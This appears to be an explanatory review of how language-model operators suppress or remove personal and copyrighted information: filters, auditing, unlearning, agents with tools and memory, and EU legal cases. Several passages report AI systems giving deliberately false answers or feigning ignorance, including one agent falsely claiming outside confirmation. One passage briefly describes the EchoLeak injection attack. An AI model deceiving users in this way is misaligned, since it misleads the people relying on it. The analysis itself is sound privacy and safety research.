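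The operator has to choose γ, and a stricter limit means withholding more. Some database researchers want the limit to be close to zero. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* adopts "full deniability", which aims to prevent a user from learning anything about a secret, and criticises systems that prevent only its exact reconstruction. For the woman's birthplace, full deniability could rule out naming her parents' home town, her primary school or the local newspaper that reported her swimming medals.

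It is not always clear what the operator wants to withhold. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a system that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. That sentence does not name Paris, but almost every reader knows that the tower is there and can work out the rest. A reader's own knowledge matters just as much with private facts. A neighbour who already knows about the twin brother needs only one answer from the chatbot, and the operator cannot know which neighbours know about him. More generally, theoretical work finds that no filter can be complete against a determined questioner.

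### What a refusal gives away

Database researchers worked on a similar problem before chatbots existed. A hospital might let researchers ask for totals and averages but not for any one patient's record. In query auditing, a program called an auditor looks at each new query together with the earlier queries and answers, and refuses it if the combination would reveal an individual value.

Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, gives an example of why the auditor needs this history. Let w, x, y and z each be 1 for a patient who has some condition and 0 for one who does not. The database gives three totals:

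x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1, x + z = 1

If z were 0, x and y would both have to be 1, and the first total would be at least 2. So z is 1, x and y are 0, and w is 1. Each total is harmless alone, but together they reveal all four values. If the variables could be any real numbers, many solutions would fit the same totals, and none of the four values could be worked out.

An auditor that checks the history can still reveal secrets by refusing. Suppose a database holds three numbers, a, b and c, and reports that the largest is 9. A user then asks for the larger of a and b. If the answer is 9, the auditor can safely give it, because c could be anything up to 9. If the answer is less than 9, giving it would reveal that c is 9, so the auditor refuses. Since it refuses only in that case, the refusal also reveals that c is 9.

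A refusal can even reveal every value. In another of Shmatikov's examples, the database reports that three numbers add up to 15 but refuses to give the largest. Knowing the largest would reveal the other two only if all three were equal, so each must be 5.

For a filter, Bayes' rule measures how much a refusal reveals. Let r and f again be the shares of target and other answers that the filter blocks. After a refusal,

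new odds = old odds × r/f

In the earlier example, r was 0.95 and f was 0.002, so a refusal multiplies the odds by 475. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 1% chance that the woman wrote an unsigned letter in the local paper, asks the chatbot who wrote it and gets a refusal. If nobody else on the list of targets could plausibly have written it, the neighbour should now put the chance at about 83%. Reducing false blocks makes f smaller, so each refusal from a more accurate filter reveals more.

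### Refusing without looking at the secret

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed that the decision to refuse a query should depend only on that query and the earlier queries and answers. The user already has this information and could predict the decision without access to the database, so the user learns nothing from a refusal.

In the example with three numbers, such an auditor must refuse to give the larger of a and b whatever their values are, because as far as the user knows, only c might be 9. The refusal no longer reveals c, but the auditor now also withholds harmless answers. If each number is equally likely to be the largest, two thirds of these refusals are unnecessary. In the formula for the odds, r and f are now both 1, so a refusal leaves the odds unchanged.

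*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes another auditor whose refusals are meant to reveal no information. It handles queries for sums, maxima, minima and mixtures of these.

A filter that reads the answer generally fails Kenthapadi and colleagues' condition, because the answer depends on what the model has learned. The problem is worst if the filter also has the correct answer, as the verifier in the conformal system did. If it blocks the correct answer, "Lyon", but lets "Nantes" through, a refusal suggests that the model's draft was right. The operator could instead block any statement about where the woman was born, true or false. A refusal would then reveal only that the model had drafted an answer, but that still tells the user something if the model sometimes replies that it has no information.

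An operator can meet the condition by refusing before the model writes anything, using only the question and a list of targets. A refusal to say where the woman was born would then be the same whether the model had learned "Lyon", "Nantes" or nothing. But this works only if the system can tell from the question that it concerns a target. The question about the unsigned letter does not mention the woman, so the system has to read the draft to find her name. It must then either refuse, which hints at the author, or give an answer that names her. It could refuse every question about who wrote an unsigned letter, but then it would also refuse to say who wrote the *Federalist Papers*, which first appeared under a pseudonym.

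The condition also doesn't hide who is on the list. ChatGPT users discovered several blocked names because answers stopped at them. Someone who has asked for privacy may not want others to know they asked. The operator could hide who had asked by refusing to give any private individual's birthplace, but this would also withhold the birthplaces of many people who had never objected.

Databases can also add random noise to the data or the answers, as Shmatikov mentions. A slightly inaccurate average may still be useful to a researcher. Noise doesn't work for a birthplace, because replacing Lyon with Nantes makes the answer false. The closest equivalent is perhaps a vaguer answer, such as "in France".

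### Refusing openly or rewriting silently

Since a refusal can draw attention to a secret, an operator may prefer to rewrite the answer so that nobody notices the change. The system can leave out a detail, replace it with another, or claim not to know it, which is false if the model has the information.

The case for omitting the target without telling the reader is strongest when the target is a small part of a longer answer. Leaving the woman out of her school's history doesn't make the history false, since any short history omits most of the staff. A note that the chatbot had removed a teacher's name might make a reader curious about her. Someone who asked for less exposure would reasonably prefer that there be no note.

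An open refusal is better than a silent rewrite when the user's question is about the target. The user learns that the chatbot will not help and can look elsewhere. If the filter has confused two people with the same name, the user also has a reason to complain. After a silent rewrite, the user may never discover that anything is missing.

False replacements are much harder to defend than omissions. ALU invents a quiet evening for Krum at the Yule Ball, which does little harm because he is fictional. But a family historian given an invented birthplace may copy it into a family tree and spend weeks searching the wrong town's records. Feigned ignorance can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. If an employer asks whether the woman published the paper listed on her CV, and the chatbot says it knows of no such paper, the employer may conclude that she made it up.

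False answers also have to agree with one another. If the chatbot gives the woman's birthplace as Nantes but still gives her twin brother's as Lyon, a reader can see that something is wrong. To keep the answers consistent, the operator would have to change the brother's birthplace too, and then perhaps the family's address and the name of the hospital. In the family of six, where hiding one relationship meant withholding ten facts, the chatbot might instead have to give ten false answers.

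An operator can reduce the conflict between honesty and secrecy by warning users, in every answer about a private individual, that the chatbot may leave out personal details. The warning's wording depends only on the kind of question, so it doesn't reveal whether the system removed anything. The system can then omit a target from a long answer without implying that the answer is complete. Users still can't tell whether a particular answer leaves something out, and they may stop reading a warning that appears so often.

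## What stays in the model, its memory and its tools

An output filter leaves the model's knowledge intact and creates new sensitive material, including blocked drafts and a list of the people who asked for privacy. A user who can only ask questions has to infer a withheld fact from answers and refusals. An employee who can read the system's logs may find the fact in a blocked draft, and a thief with a copy of the model can question it without the filter.

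### What a filter leaves in place

The woman's birthplace stays in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the filter can get it by asking. Abilities the model gained from disputed data also stay, such as the general skill at mathematics in Yoon and colleagues' example. An operator can't put such a skill on a list of targets without blocking much ordinary mathematics.

Pipelines also leave drafts behind. ALU's logs could hold its unrestricted draft. For an average question about one of the WPU people, the conformal system's logs could hold about ten rejected answers, each with a note on what it reveals. An operator can delete this material once the user has an answer, but will then have little evidence for investigating a complaint about a false block.

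The list of targets is perhaps the most awkward leftover, because it did not exist before the filter. It takes the woman's name from among millions in the training data and puts it with those of a few hundred people who wanted to be left out. A keyword filter can store a hash of each name, a code that nobody can turn back into the name directly. But someone who steals the file can hash every name in a telephone directory and look for matches. A language model that checks answers needs the names in readable form, and some verifiers also need the facts that must be withheld.

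The table shows what a person can reach at each access level.

| Left behind | Answers only | Internal steps | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The withheld fact | Through leaks and inference | In any draft that states it | By asking the model without the filter |
| Abilities gained from the data | In ordinary answers | In answers and drafts | In full |
| Blocked drafts | No | Yes | No, but the model can write new ones |
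| List of targets | By testing names for refusals | In the filter's instructions | Only if the list comes with the model |

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) use a similar scale to decide how much protection each kind of information needs. They consider suppression enough for copyrighted text, since the usual attacker gets the public product to reproduce it. For personal data, they want a change in the model's internal representations. For hazardous knowledge and planted triggers, they require equivalence to a retrained model, and they report that no method they reviewed reliably achieves it.

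This standard for hazardous knowledge assumes that the attacker may have the weights. A company could reasonably accept a weaker standard as long as it can keep its weights private. The scale also describes attacks on a single model, so it has no level for an employee who reads a pipeline's logs.

If a company switches the filter off for approved researchers, in line with the WMDP paper's proposal, access to the knowledge depends on an account and a contract. A password stolen from a researcher then gives a thief access to much more than one stolen from a public user. If the company removed the knowledge instead, it would have to train and run a second model for the researchers, but nobody could recover the knowledge from the public model by switching off a filter.

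### Fine-tuning may only suppress as well

Fine-tuning has one clear advantage over a filter: it changes the weights, so a thief who copies them copies the change too. But the model may still contain the knowledge. RMU, for example, distorts the model's internal activations on a subject so that its answers become confused. Yoon and colleagues argue that none of the common methods, from gradient ascent to refusal training, generally produces a model that matches a retrained one.

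In one cited study, supposedly forgotten information came back after a small amount of further fine-tuning. In another, it came back after quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. The unlearning had probably changed many weights only slightly, and rounding erased those changes. If so, a company could accidentally restore a forgotten fact by quantising a model to save money.

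Shankar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about methods published up to mid-2026. They point out that gradient ascent, often described as training in reverse, takes the model along a new path instead of retracing the steps by which it learned. This new path leaves most of the underlying representations intact.

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces without asking the model to answer anything. They paired each question that names a subject, such as Harry Potter, with a version that has the identity removed, and computed the difference between the model's internal numbers for the two. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't. On ten models, every measure they tried separated the Harry Potter books from TOFU's invented authors.

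They then applied five fine-tuning methods to three models and tried to recover the suppressed subjects with four kinds of attack. The more scattered the differences were, the harder it was to recover a subject by putting related examples in the prompt. This correlation was only moderate, at about 0.5 in magnitude, and the success of other attacks correlated with other measures, sometimes in the opposite direction. An operator could use such a test as a warning that knowledge remains, but a good result would not prove that the knowledge is gone.

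Fine-tuning and filtering are more alike than one might expect from their names. Someone with the weights can bypass a filter without any effort, but would usually need some effort to undo fine-tuning.

### Leaving the data out of training

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured that effort in *DETER*. They cite earlier research that found that filtering unwanted documents out of the training data is much more durable than fine-tuning a finished model. They asked whether a developer could do even better by training the model against those documents while it learns everything else.

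They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights from scratch. A classifier ranked the documents in an educational web collection by medical content, and they removed the highest-ranked documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. Their new method took one step of gradient ascent on a portion of the removed documents for every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text.

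The attack fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on everything. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Method | 113 million weights | 521 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
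| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during training | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the new method needed 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone. Applying RMU after training increased the resources needed for the attack by only about half. The new method reduced performance on general text only slightly, but it reduced performance on biology, the nearest subject, somewhat more than filtering alone did.

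The attack needed little data in absolute terms. Glarou and Jaggi trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model saw roughly 20 billion tokens. Restoring its ability to predict medical text took 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of that, or some 300 papers of 7,000 tokens each. Someone who has the weights and a good graphics card could do this easily, though documents about weapons are harder to collect than medical papers. Predicting papers equally well also does not restore every ability, since at the end of the attack the model still did worse on medical exam questions than the one with filtering alone.

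These results also complicate the retraining definition. If the removed documents are the forget set, the model with filtering alone is the retrained model, yet only 0.10 million tokens of further training brought it up to the level of a model trained on everything. The more resistant model is further from the definition of removal, because it had seen some of the forbidden documents and been trained against them. A developer who wants to release weights safely may still prefer it because it is harder to misuse, but someone who objects to any use of her data would not.

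Neither method helps the woman if she writes to the company after it has trained the model, whereas a filter can start blocking a new name the same afternoon. Both methods also require the developer to recognise the unwanted documents in advance, which is easier for medicine than for one private person. Their advantage grew with model size, but the experiments stopped at about a billion weights, far smaller than the models companies sell.

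### Why a model without the data still needs a filter

A model can produce unwanted text without having learned it from the unwanted documents. Bogen and colleagues' Spider-Man example showed that a model can generalise to something its developer deleted. A user can also supply the missing information. If the neighbour pastes a newspaper article about the woman into the chat and asks for a summary, a model trained without her name can state her birthplace. Similarly, a user might paste a technical paper on a hazardous subject and ask for simpler instructions. A model with good general knowledge of chemistry could help even if its developer had removed every document on that subject.

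Yoon and colleagues' definition suggests that removal has not failed in these cases. A retrained model would also summarise the pasted article, and the company never promised otherwise. That is a fair defence of the definition, but an operator who wants to keep the information out of answers still needs a second tool. An output filter can catch the birthplace wherever it came from, though it is less clear that it should do so here, since the neighbour already has the article.

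Glarou and Jaggi's main tests do not cover this situation, because their attacker changes the weights. In many products, however, nobody has to paste anything, because the model can look up the answer.

### Tools that find the answer again

An agent here is a language model that can call tools, such as a web search or a database, and read the results before it answers. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how a fine-tuned model behaves as an agent. Their main test used 100 of the famous people in RWKU, and they also used MUSE's questions about the Harry Potter books. The scores in the table measure how much the model's answers to questions about targets overlap with the correct answers, so lower is better.

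| System | RWKU, Qwen3 4B | RWKU, Qwen3 8B | MUSE, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.7 | 58.2 | 37.9 |
| Original model with tools | 74.6 | 86.7 | 43.3 |
| After NPO | 44.6 | 28.3 | 9.7 |
| After NPO, with tools | 68.6 | 86.0 | 29.8 |
| After NPO and tool training, with tools | 47.5 | 33.8 | 15.8 |

NPO lowered the eight-billion-parameter model's score by about 30 points when it worked alone and by less than one point when it had tools. Part of that difference could have come from the agent's instructions, which differ from an ordinary prompt. Chen and colleagues checked this by running the smaller model in the same agent software with the tools switched off. Its score after NPO was 45.8, only 1.2 points higher than when it worked alone, and switching the tools on added another 22.8 points.

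In one of their examples, they asked the fine-tuned model where the horror writer King was born. Without tools, it answered that Robert Louis Stevenson was born in Edinburgh. With tools, it searched, reported that it had found no specific result, and then gave Stephen King's birthplace as Portland, Maine, "based on general knowledge". The fact had apparently stayed in the weights, and the longer exchange, rather than any search result, led the model to state it.

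### Training an agent not to look

Chen and colleagues' remedy, Agentic Tool Unlearning (ATU), adds a second round of training after NPO. Despite its name, it aims at suppression. The model tries each question several times in a simulated environment with working tools, and another language model scores the whole attempt, including the searches. When asked about a target, the model gains 1 point for a refusal or an uninformative answer. It loses half a point for a search for the target, even one that finds nothing, and 2 points for an answer that discloses the target. On other questions, it gains points for correct answers and loses them for needless refusals.

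The training then compares the attempts with one another. If R is an attempt's score, its advantage is

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. If four attempts score 1, 1, −0.5 and −2, the mean is −0.125, so the training favours the two refusals, which scored 1. Another term keeps the model close to the version produced by NPO.

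ATU brought the scores most of the way back to those of the model without tools. On RWKU, the smaller model still called a tool for 63.6% of the questions about targets, compared with 76.6% before. Its score on neighbouring facts fell from 60.6 to 55.8, but the larger model's rose from 80.7 to 85.7, so it is unclear whether ATU harms related knowledge. Performance on unrelated tools, such as a calendar and a package index, changed little.

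The protection weakens under attack. When Chen and colleagues added a one-sentence instruction to retrieve information before answering, the smaller model's score rose from 47.5 to 59.6, which is still much better than the 89.9 of the model with NPO alone. On questions that the model had not seen in this training, the score fell from 52.6 to 36.8. This is encouraging, but the test covered only 19 questions about Stephen King.

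Like ALU, ATU also produces false answers. Chen and colleagues asked who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, which is by H. P. Lovecraft. After ATU, the agent named another horror writer, Ramsey Campbell, and claimed that outside knowledge confirmed it. Chen and colleagues present this as a success because the answer no longer contains the target. The scoring scheme for targets does not penalise false answers, so the training does not discourage them.

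It is debatable whether finding a public fact with a search engine counts as a failure, since anyone can look up where Stephen King was born. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to cases where the system must not disclose the target, and they argue that naming the source of a retrieved passage does not satisfy that requirement. For the woman, the answer depends on what she asked for. A search that finds her article in a newspaper archive is a failure if she wanted the chatbot to stop telling people where she was born, but not if she only wanted the article out of the training data.

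ATU is designed for a developer who releases a model's weights and cannot control which tools other people attach to them. A company that runs the whole system can instead filter the final answer, which is simpler because the filter can treat a retrieved birthplace the same way as a remembered one. Chen and colleagues compare ATU with other ways of training the model but not with such a filter. They also suggest adding controls on the tools and monitoring for searches about targets.

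### What an assistant remembers

Many assistants also keep notes between conversations. If a user mentions in March that the woman was born in Lyon, the assistant may store the sentence, include it in a summary of the week and use it in an answer in June. Changing the model's weights in April would not change the stored sentence or the summary.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, built a test set, AUBench, for systems like this. It extends TOFU's 200 fictional authors with a memory store and a fixed collection of 800 web pages that the agent can search without going online. Their definition of success considers the worst case:

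Rec = sup over c, s of the average recovery score

Here c is the setting, such as the model alone or with memory, and s is any permitted way of questioning it. The symbol sup means the highest value that any combination of c and s can reach or approach. The system counts as having forgotten the targets if Rec stays below a chosen limit and its usefulness on everything else falls by no more than a second limit. The experiments are less demanding than this definition because they use the same prompt and settings for each method within a model family and do not search for the most damaging questions.

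Lin and colleagues applied three fine-tuning methods to two eight-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen, with ten authors as targets. They scored each answer by its word overlap with a reference, calculated as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both. The table shows the scores, in percent, averaged over the six altered models.

| Setting | Target authors | Other authors |
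|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 29.7 | 34.9 |
| With memory | 33.7 | 56.8 |
| With search | 12.9 | 17.3 |
| With both | 20.6 | 39.8 |

Memory raised the score on targets for five of the six models. The largest increase, from 16.8 to 30.1, was for Qwen after a method called KL minimisation. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory restores access to the forgotten facts. But they state in the caption to their overview diagram that the memory and the search collection never contained the targets. Elsewhere they describe a search collection with records on all 200 authors, which would include the targets.

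The scores fit the caption better, at least for memory. If the store held the same kind of notes on every author, scores on the target authors should have risen about as much as scores on the others, but they rose by 4 points compared with 22. Notes about other authors could have produced the smaller increase by showing the model what a typical answer looks like, or by prompting it to recall facts still in its weights. AUBench therefore provides only weak evidence that deleted facts return through memory, although it is easy to see how they could.

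Scores fell when the agents could search, which seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, whose agents recovered most of what NPO had suppressed. The difference probably lies in how well the agents used their tools, since an agent that cannot use a search engine leaks little but is also not very useful. In AUBench, search also halved the scores on authors that the agents were supposed to know. Qwen returned nothing for 58% of target questions after one method, and in one example it answered a question about an author called Raven Marais with details of someone else's childhood.

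The results with both memory and search show why an operator should test the whole system. KL minimisation gave the lowest score on targets when Qwen worked alone, but the highest, 36.9, in the complete agent. The agent hardly ever called the search tool in that setting, so the increase must have come mostly from memory or the weights. Lin and colleagues did not give the original models memory or tools, so it is unclear how much of any score reflects a failure to forget.

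### Deleting from memory and weights together

*Agentic Unlearning* describes Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, a method for breaking the loop between the model's weights and the assistant's memory. "Backflow" is the paper's term for the return of a deleted fact. This can happen when the assistant retrieves an old note, uses it in an answer and saves the answer as a new note. It can also happen when the model reproduces the fact from its weights and the assistant writes it back into a memory that the operator has just cleaned.

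The method starts with memory, where it keeps a graph linking each stored conversation to the summaries, reflections and other records derived from it. When a deletion request arrives, the system adds the conversation's identifier to a blocklist so that no search can return it. It then follows the links and deletes records that depend only on that conversation. It keeps records that also have other sources, because deleting them would destroy information that nobody asked to remove. The method changes the weights last, training the model to answer questions about the deleted material with the same spread of probabilities as a model with random weights.

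The shared records are a weak point. Suppose a weekly summary draws on five conversations, one of which gave the woman's birthplace, Lyon. The system keeps the summary because the other four conversations support it, and the summary may still contain "Lyon". The paper describes marking some records as outdated, but that is safe only if the system rewrites them or stops using them. This description is inconsistent with the paper's formal definition, which requires deleting everything derived from the target, including shared records.

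The blocklist stores identifiers, which reveal less than names would, but each identifier blocks only the old record. If the model recalls the fact and the assistant saves it again, the new record gets an identifier that isn't on the blocklist. The method therefore has to change the model's weights too.

The experiments used a medical model with eight billion parameters and a memory of 2,000 entries. On one set of exam questions, memory accuracy on 100 forgotten items fell from 78% to 14%, while accuracy on retained items rose from 54% to 56%. The model itself still answered 73% of the forgotten questions correctly, down from 89%.

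The 73% accuracy is probably lower than removing the 100 items should produce. The original system correctly answered 91% of similar questions that it had not seen, because it could work them out from general medicine. A model retrained without the 100 items should score about as well on them. By pushing accuracy down to 73%, the method suppressed answers that the model could have worked out without having seen those items.

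Most of that fall came from changing the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten questions was 74.3% without the memory deletion and 85.7% with memory deletion alone. Membership inference was less successful when the method both changed the weights and deleted from memory. In a separate experiment on how to clean the memory, accuracy on forgotten questions was 88.3% after deleting the targeted entries, 82.7% after rebuilding the search index, and 72.0% after rebuilding the whole memory from retained records, so ordinary deletion had evidently left usable traces.

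There is less evidence for backflow itself. In a short simulated sequence, retrieval of deleted records fell from 100% to 0%, and a case study illustrates how a fact can return when the operator cleans only one side. Neither shows how often facts would return over months of ordinary use.

### Checking every way out

A filter on the final answer covers facts from the weights, the memory and the tools, but an agent also sends text elsewhere. To find the woman's employer, it may put her name into a web search, which reveals to the search company that someone is asking about her. It may write her birthplace into a shared calendar or email it to a colleague. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* cites EchoLeak, an attack in which a specially written input caused a commercial agent to send data from one connected application to the outside. To prevent such leaks, the operator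 has to check searches, messages and new memory entries as well as answers. Each extra check adds delay and may block harmless text by mistake.

The survey also proposes a test for claims that a whole system has removed a target. It starts by listing every path through which the information could survive, such as search indexes, caches, summaries and saved tool results. For each path p, access condition a and time h since the deletion, the tester measures the remaining influence of the target, V. The tester also measures the system's usefulness, Q, and any unintended change in other behaviour, D. The system passes only if

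V(p, a, h) ≤ ε, Q(h) ≥ η and D(h) ≤ κ

in every case, where ε, η and κ are limits that the tester sets beforehand, and ε can differ from path to path. The times matter because a deleted fact may come back after the next software update or the next conversation. If the tester skips a path, the claim has no support for that path, even if every other test succeeds.

An output filter could keep the woman's details out of the response to the user but let them through to the logs. The operator could still honestly claim that the filter works on responses, provided it says which paths it tested. The operator will not control every path. If the agent has already sent the details to another company's service, the operator can ask for their deletion, but the survey warns that a reply confirming the request does not prove that the details are gone.

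## Whether blocking outputs meets erasure and copyright duties

A company that keeps the woman's birthplace out of every answer may still have legal duties to her. A reliable filter can be enough if the law restricts only what the company discloses. If the law also restricts what the company stores, the model's weights matter too, and a filter doesn't change them. European Union data protection law covers both disclosure and storage. In copyright, a German and an English court ruled a week apart in November 2025 and reached opposite conclusions on whether a trained model contained copies of the works it was trained on.

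### Erasure and correction

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, which means any information about a person who is identified or could be. Article 17 gives people the right to have such data erased if, for example, the company no longer needs it, the company has used it unlawfully, or the person has objected and the company has no overriding reason to continue using it. Exceptions include one for freedom of expression and information, so a minister is unlikely to get their voting record erased. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected.

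Companies that train models on web text often rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets them use personal data without consent unless the person's interests outweigh theirs. The person then has a right to object, which is probably the woman's best option, since she never dealt with the company or agreed to anything. If her objection succeeds, the company must erase her data. It can look for the article in its training collection and delete it. Whether it must also address the weights depends on whether they hold personal data.

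### When a model holds personal data

In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked this question of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where Europe's national authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and only anonymous information falls outside the GDPR. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form, even though nobody can read it directly.

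A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data directly from its weights or obtain it by asking questions, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider every means that the company or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have the model, is reasonably likely to use.

The EDPB distinguishes between obtaining personal data by querying a model and extracting it directly. An output filter makes the first harder but does nothing to prevent the second. The company's own means of obtaining the data count too, even if the weights are private and outsiders cannot extract anything. Its engineers can switch the filter off, and if the model then outputs the woman's birthplace, the company would struggle to call the model anonymous. The EDPB does allow authorities to demand less testing of a model that only employees can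 reach. But the risk has to be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a model that has memorised facts about even a few people fails.

Some models can never count as anonymous, because their developers designed them to supply personal data from their training. The EDPB gives two examples: a model fine-tuned to imitate someone's voice and a model meant to answer questions about particular people. A general chatbot that readily answers "Who is...?" questions is uncomfortably close to the second example.

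The company also has to document why it considers the model anonymous. Passing tests against known attacks proves only that the model resists those attacks. If the authority finds the documents unconvincing, it can conclude that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

### How much a filter counts

A model that holds personal data can be lawful. A company relying on legitimate interests has to weigh them against the interests of the people in the data, and adding safeguards can help shift that balance in its favour. The EDPB lists output filters among the possible safeguards, along with training techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data. It also suggests letting people report memorised data and the prompts that produce it, so that the company can reproduce the problem and consider ways to unlearn the data. For data collected from the web, the company could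 keep an opt-out list, though the list would itself contain personal data about the people who opted out.

However, the EDPB warns companies not to confuse these safeguards with measures that the GDPR already requires. It describes the safeguards as going further, for example by letting people have data erased when none of the grounds in Article 17 applies. A company can therefore cite its filter as a reason why its interests outweigh the woman's, but the opinion does not establish that the filter has erased her data, because the EDPB did not decide whether blocking answers can satisfy a valid erasure request.

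Removing personal data from a model can also take the model outside the GDPR, which a filter alone cannot do. If a developer trains a model unlawfully and then makes it truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, as long as doing so involves no other personal data.

Ireland's authority has at least treated filtering as part of an acceptable package. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that Meta paused its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts in June 2024, after pressure from the authority. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and technical safeguards that included output filtering. This outcome was negotiated and was not a ruling. People could also object before the training, whereas the woman is complaining about a model that already exists.

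### OpenAI's offer to block a birthday

The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints that test whether blocking is enough. It filed one in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

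Under the GDPR's accuracy principle, a company has to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. Blocking an output stops people from reading a wrong birthday but does not give them the right one, which a public figure may well want them to find. A pipeline that rewrites answers could substitute the correct date, which might satisfy the complainant, although the wrong date could still be in the model's weights.

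The second complaint concerns a much more serious error. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025), Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) to Norway's data protection authority alleges a breach of the accuracy principle. According to its case page, noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results.

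Researchers' definition of removal does not fit this case well. No training document reported the murders, so there is nothing obvious to put in the forget set, and a model retrained without any text about Holmen might still invent a crime for him. The fine-tuning that noyb requests would probably only suppress the story. A filter that blocked any claim that Holmen had committed a crime might protect him better, because it would work regardless of why the model made the claim.

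ChatGPT no longer generates the false story. According to heise online, noyb attributes this to the chatbot's access to web search. If so, the story could return whenever the chatbot answers without searching.

Neither complaint has led to a decision. Austria's authority tried to broker a settlement over the birthday, then concluded that it could not decide the case alone. The file had reached a complaints unit at Ireland's authority by January 2025, according to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, which still listed the case as pending 19 months after filing. Ireland also took the lead on Holmen's complaint, which noyb still listed as pending more than a year and a half after filing it.

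Other cases offer little guidance. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024, partly for lacking a proper legal basis for training, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. The court had not published its reasons when the Cross-Border Data Forum wrote about the ruling. According to the Forum, no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

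### What technologists told regulators

In July 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, invited data protection regulators from around the world to question four researchers about unlearning. The researchers included Ken Ziyu Liu and Pratyush Maini, whose work on unlearning appears earlier. Gray and Smith (2025) summarise the discussion in *Technologist Roundtable*. They attribute no views to the regulators and take no position on whether personal data legally exists within a model.

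The researchers agreed that developers did not yet routinely unlearn data by retraining models or changing their weights. Most used filters. Changing the weights was risky because a model's knowledge is entangled, so unlearning facts about bioweapons could make it worse at science or even at writing essays. Collecting deletion requests until the next scheduled retraining might not work either, because companies may increasingly update existing models instead of training new ones.

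According to the summary, suppressing outputs is also no substitute for deleting training data when the law applies to what a model was trained on. Deleting the data may not stop unwanted output either, since a model may still infer the missing fact or get it from a user.

At least one researcher argued that users can jailbreak filters, and that what a model stores should matter regardless of what it normally outputs. Another suggested options beyond unlearning, such as paying or crediting people for their data. Payment makes sense for a songwriter but would do little for Holmen.

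The researchers also wanted each method to be tested against its legal purpose. A method meant to prevent copyright infringement might be judged on whether the model still outputs the exact wording, while one meant to protect privacy should be judged on whether the model still outputs the facts in any wording.

### The Munich court finds a copy

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training. Users could get long, nearly exact passages of the lyrics from ChatGPT with prompts as simple as "What are the lyrics to the song [title]?", according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*.

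OpenAI argued that its models learn statistical patterns from the whole of the training data and do not store particular texts, and that users are responsible for what they prompt a model to write. The Regional Court of Munich rejected both arguments on 11 November 2025. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes the main steps in its reasoning. The judges compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and decided that the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. They concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model", and that it did not matter whether one called this storing text or learning patterns.

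European copyright law covers copies that people can perceive only with technical help, so it did not matter to the court that the lyrics existed as probabilities spread over many weights. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* explains that the court compared lyrics stored this way to an mp3 file, which is still a copy of the song even though it does not reproduce the recording exactly.

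OpenAI also relied on an exception that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that a developer may extract information such as grammatical rules and common terms. But the model had taken in the full lyrics, which went beyond analysis and harmed the authors' ability to earn money from their work. The court held OpenAI responsible for the answers because it had chosen the training data, designed the model and run the service, and the users had asked only simple questions.

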